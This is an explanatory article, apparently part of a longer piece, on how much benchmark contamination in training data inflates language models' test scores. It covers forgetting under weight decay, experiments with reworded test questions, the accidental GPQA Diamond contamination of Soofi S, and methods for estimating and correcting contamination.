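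They saw similar forgetting in OLMo 7B. Adding four copies of four tests partway through its training raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After they continued for 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with early exposure and also found a lot of forgetting, but questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage.

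Bordt and colleagues also estimated how much larger models forget. Many training procedures shrink all of a model's parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The share of an early update that survives t later steps is:

share left = (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − ηₜλ)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, which sets the size of the updates, and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. By this measure, OLMo 7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This estimate is rough, because early data also affects the course of later training. The small model forgot faster than the formula predicts.

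A model is less likely to forget a famous exam, because copies of a popular past paper appear throughout the training data. Bordt and colleagues found the largest score gains for questions spread evenly over training. A developer may also use old exam questions in post-training, when little training remains in which the model could forget them.

### Training on reworded questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions in three tests, then trained finished models on the new versions. For MMLU, they went through the reworded test 16 times. One of these models, with 13 billion parameters, reached the level of GPT-4, which shows how large the effect of late exposure can be.

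| Test | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Even Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama's score to 93.7%, or 80.9% when the options were in Chinese too.

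Text matching missed the reworded questions because it looks for identical runs of words. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and in its reworded version the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". In a trial on three MMLU subjects, a search for matching runs of ten words found none of the reworded questions. The method partly guaranteed this result, since the program reworded each question until a detector no longer recognised it. But reworded questions also get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model had generated.

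The experiment shows how much heavy exposure to a test late in training can raise a model's score, but not how much a few web pages would. Some of the gain may also have come from getting used to the test's format. A good control for this is a model trained only on the practice questions that come with a test. Xiao and Cheng included this control among 74 deliberately trained Llama 2 models. They then examined 47 public models and concluded that contamination raises scores but rarely changes which model ranks higher.

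*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a smaller amount of exposure. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six tests. The exposed copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. Its score was higher on AIME 2025 (40.0% compared with 21.7%) but the same on another contest, AMC 2023 (77.5%). A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so training on many more clean examples raised the average more than including three copies of the tests did.

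### An accident with GPQA Diamond

A less artificial case became known in July 2026. Soofi S, an open-weight model from a German consortium, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 32 billion parameters for each token. Its developers included reworded practice questions from 25 tests in the last quarter of pretraining, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). By mistake, they also included reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

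The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) attributes the problem to a misleading label. The dataset site Hugging Face lists all of GPQA under "train", and the developers' software selected practice questions by that label. Outsiders noticed the problem after the consortium published its training data.

During training, Soofi S's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, an extra 22 of the 198 questions. The rise looked like normal progress, so nobody noticed the contamination. The best available comparison is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture and scored 33.8%. If Soofi S would also have scored 33.8% without contamination, the 9.6-point gap would mean it recalled the answers to about one question in seven.

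That estimate is very uncertain. With only 198 questions, the gap has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way from chance alone. The two models' training data also differed in many other respects, and Droste and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to the reasoning material in the same phase. Repeating that phase without the GPQA questions would give a much better estimate but take about 60,000 hours of processor time. The developers instead dropped GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages, which left the ranking of the 16 models unchanged.

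Even if exposure caused the whole gap, its effect was far smaller than the gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the practice set made up only about 0.05% of the data in that phase.

Cursor, which makes programming tools, has also disclosed that its code was in the training data of the model Grok 4.5. A disclosure like this is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, the exposure affected a score.

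### When exposed questions show no gain

Some studies find that exposure to a test doesn't raise scores, or even lowers them. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three 7-billion-parameter models questions from MMLU and asked for the answer options. They counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced all the options exactly, which happened for about 7% of the test. The models' accuracy was 47.2% lower on these questions than on the others. The 47.2% must be a relative drop, since Llama 2 7B, one of the three models, gets only about 45% of MMLU right.

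The two groups contain different questions, so the result doesn't show that memorising a question makes a model worse at it. A model may also remember a question's options without remembering which one is correct. Some MMLU options are easy to guess even without having seen the question. Several algebra questions, for example, give two statements and offer "True, True", "False, False" and the two mixed combinations. A model could fill these in and still find the algebra hard. Xu and colleagues argue that the memorised questions were relatively simple, because most don't appear in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. But the models' low scores suggest that these questions weren't simple for them.

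Developers often compare a model's scores on questions that match its training text with its scores on questions that don't. *HRM-Text* (2026) did this for two small models and found a significant benefit only for the larger model on the reading test DROP. That benefit disappeared when the researchers looked for matching runs of 20 tokens instead of 13. The model still scored 81.1% on the 5,904 DROP questions with no matching text, so most of its score clearly didn't depend on exposure. However, the researchers counted a benefit only if four overlapping comparisons were all significant, a strict rule that could miss small effects.

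A similar method has sometimes found larger gains. Bordt and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers used one to estimate gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning. These estimates can be too high or too low if the matching questions differ in difficulty from the rest, as they probably did on GPT-4's law school test. Reworded copies can also go undetected among the supposedly clean questions and make the benefit look smaller.

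Random insertion avoids both problems, and a developer could build it into the training of a commercial model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test questions to the training data at known rates, measuring how much they raise that model's score, and using the result to correct for contamination. The developer would have to contaminate part of the test deliberately.

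### What decides the size of the gain

The gain in score depends heavily on the model, as well as on the number and timing of the copies. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Leading models are far larger, which should help them remember, but they also train on far more text, so each question is a smaller share of what they see. None of these experiments used a model close to that size, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

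A better model also has less room to improve. With 144 copies, all four models in Bordt and colleagues' table scored about 95% or 96%. The smallest gained 54 points and the largest 43, because the largest could already answer more of the questions.

In these experiments, the researchers nearly always inserted questions into the training data together with their answers, so the results are a poor guide to an exam whose answer key never reached the web.

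An old exam that appears once, early in trillions of tokens of training text, probably doesn't measurably raise a model's score on that exam. If hundreds of sites carry the solutions and the developer also uses the questions in post-training, a model that would otherwise get half the exam wrong could score many points higher.
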